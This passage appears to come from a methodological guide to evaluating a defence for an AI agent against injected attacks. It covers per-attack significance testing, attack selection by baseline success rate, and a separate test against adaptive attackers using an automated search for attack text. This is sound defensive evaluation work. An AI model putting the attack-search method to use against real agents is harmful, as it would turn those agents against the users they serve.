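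Because the ten runs of each attack are related, the significance test should compare the two success rates attack by attack, or task by task if several attacks share a user task. With only 22 attacks, the developer should also check that the benefit doesn't come from a few attacks of the same type.

The selected set in the table gives better evidence that the defence works, because the defence's effect there is large compared with the noise. The full set shows that the defence would prevent about eight successes in every 1,000 attacks if real attacks resembled the collection.

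If too few attacks had survived the selection, or the new baseline ASR had been below 30%, the developer would have needed stronger attacks. The developer could have run an automated search that used the same number of queries on each version, pooled the texts it found, and put them through steps 3 to 5.

The developer needs a separate test to find out how well the defence works against attackers who adapt. They could pick 40 combinations of user task and attacker goal at random, run the same search for attack text against each version of the agent, and then rerun the best text found for each combination. The result should go in its own row of the table, with the search method and the number of queries, because the two versions will have faced different attacks.
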